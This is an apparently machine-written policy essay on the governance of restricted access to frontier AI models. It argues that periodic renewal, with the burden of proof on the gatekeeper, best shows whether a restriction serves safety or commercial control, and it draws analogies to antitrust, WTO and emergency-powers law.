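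A May draft of the executive order gave the government 90 days to review new models. According to CNN's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, many AI companies wanted a shorter review because models were developing so quickly. Cutting the period to 30 days shortened the time when only officials and the developer have the model, which makes government control less likely, but it mostly helped the developers. The order tells agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group, so it is unsurprising that nobody set a limit on how long everyone else must wait.

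The wait for GPT-5.6 was short, which is reassuring about the officials who made the decision, but future officials would be just as free to take longer.

### When a good reason expires in law

The American antitrust case against Jerrold Electronics shows how a court can treat a restriction that was justified at first. Jerrold made equipment for community antenna systems, which brought television to towns with poor reception. Quimbee's *United States v. Jerrold Electronics Corp* explains that when the business was new, Jerrold sold only complete systems and required a service contract because the early equipment was unreliable. Making customers take one product to get another, known as tying, usually breaks antitrust law. Jerrold argued that badly assembled systems would fail and ruin the whole industry's reputation.

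Van Dusen (1960), the trial judge in *United States v. Jerrold Electronics Corporation*, accepted that Jerrold's policy of selling only complete systems was reasonable at first. But the industry had matured, and Jerrold couldn't show that the policy had stayed reasonable for as long as the company used it, even allowing for some time to notice the change and adjust. Van Dusen held that the policy had been unlawful for part of that time. The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in March 1961.

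The judge put the burden on the company to justify the later years separately from the first ones. He also allowed for delay. By that standard, Anthropic did well in the autumn, when it opened Mythos to applications a week after its researchers wrote that models with similar abilities had arrived.

### Provisional measures in trade law

The WTO's rule on provisional health measures, Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, obliges a government to keep checking. The Appellate Body explained its terms in 1999 in *Japan – Agricultural Products II*. A provisional measure has to meet all four of these conditions:

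1. The scientific evidence is insufficient to assess the risk properly.
2. The country bases the measure on the relevant information that it does have.
3. The country tries to get the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment.
4. The country reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

To keep out the codling moth, a pest that damages apples and other fruit, Japan made exporters prove that fumigation worked on each variety separately. The United States objected that variety made no difference. Japan had collected studies, but they didn't examine whether variety mattered, so Japan failed the third condition. It also failed the fourth, the duty to review. That duty had applied since the treaty took effect in January 1995, and the Appellate Body found that Japan could have obtained the missing information fairly easily.

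A reasonable period therefore depends on how hard it is to get better evidence. Testers can compare a restricted model with a new open-weight one in weeks, so a gatekeeper would have little excuse for going a year without reviewing a restriction. The evidence would also have to address the right question. A developer could publish monthly figures on how many flaws its partners had found without showing whether attackers could now do the same work with a free model.

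### How often renewal becomes routine

Renewal requirements can become a formality. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a state of emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, ten days after militants took American hostages in Tehran. Iran freed the hostages in January 1981, but by November 2024 presidents of both parties had renewed the emergency 45 times. For decades they have given almost the same reason, that relations with Iran aren't normal and that the two countries are still carrying out agreements from 1981. This may be true, but the president who wants the power also decides whether to keep it. The Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end an emergency, but neither house voted on ending one until 2019.

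Renewal was less automatic when another body had to agree. Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records with the approval of a secret court, and it was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it nine times. Five of those extensions lasted about three months or less, mostly to postpone an argument. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency had been using the section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and in 2015 Congress renewed it only after banning that practice. The section lapsed in March 2020, when the House, the Senate and the president couldn't agree on another extension.

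In 2011, before the public knew about the bulk collection of phone records, Congress extended Section 215 of the Patriot Act for four years. The next expiry date, in 2015, gave Congress a chance to change the law, and it did so because Snowden had disclosed the collection. A renewal is therefore informative only if the reviewer can refuse it and knows how the gatekeeper has used its power.

### The objection to fixed dates

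A restriction with a fixed end date expires even if the risk it addresses remains. If Anthropic had promised in April to sell Mythos Preview without special safeguards after 90 days, the restriction would have ended on 6 July. At the rate maintainers were patching in May, many of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported would probably still have been unfixed. Attackers would also have known in advance when the model would become available.

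Fixed dates also encourage gatekeepers to choose distant ones. A sincere developer that fears releasing a dangerous model too early may promise to open access in two years, and Linden can make the same promise without giving anything up. If the sincere developer picks a short period and has to extend it, it will seem to have broken its word.

When a restriction ends, the next milder one could replace it. A withheld model could be opened to tiers of vetted users, and a model limited to those tiers could go on general sale with filters. A mistake at either step would be partly reversible. Publishing a model's weights can't be reversed, so no fixed date should ever require it.

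### Which design separates the motives

Periodic renewal is the best way to tell whether a restriction is motivated by safety or by exclusive control, provided that the gatekeeper carries the burden of proof and someone else decides whether to renew. This is because the gatekeeper must state, on a known date, what danger remains.

Linden and Harrow, its safety-minded counterpart, both restricted access to their models, and in the sixth month an open-weight model matched them. Suppose the companies have to apply for renewal every three months. In the third month they submit the same evidence and both succeed, so the reviewer learns nothing about their motives. In the sixth month Harrow doesn't apply. Linden does, but it can no longer cite the risk from criminals, because they can download a substitute. It says instead that competitors might copy its model. The reviewer now has two dated applications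 from Linden that give different reasons for the same restriction. Even if the reviewer wrongly approved the second, other people could question the record.

With an end date, both companies would open access on the same day. That would satisfy the excluded hospitals, but nobody would learn which company had wanted to keep them out. With an end condition, Linden could keep saying that its filters weren't good enough. An end date protects well against a bad gatekeeper, and better than renewal does if no competent reviewer exists, but it reveals much less about motives unless the gatekeeper tries to escape it.

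Renewal takes Harrow little extra work, since it has to track the danger anyway to know when to open access. Renewal would be easy for Linden too if the reviewer approved everything, as the Iran notices suggest can happen. A three-month interval seems about right while open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. With monthly reviews, the reviewer would soon be rereading the same file, and with yearly ones, a restriction could stay in place for most of a year after the reason for it had gone.

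Anthropic will face a small version of this test in January, when it must either begin training its next model or, as Amodei warned, extend the delay because it isn't satisfied with its progress. An extension would hold back Anthropic's own researchers too, so it would be weak evidence that the company wants control. The pause on general release mostly affects customers, and Anthropic has no deadline for explaining why that pause is still in force.
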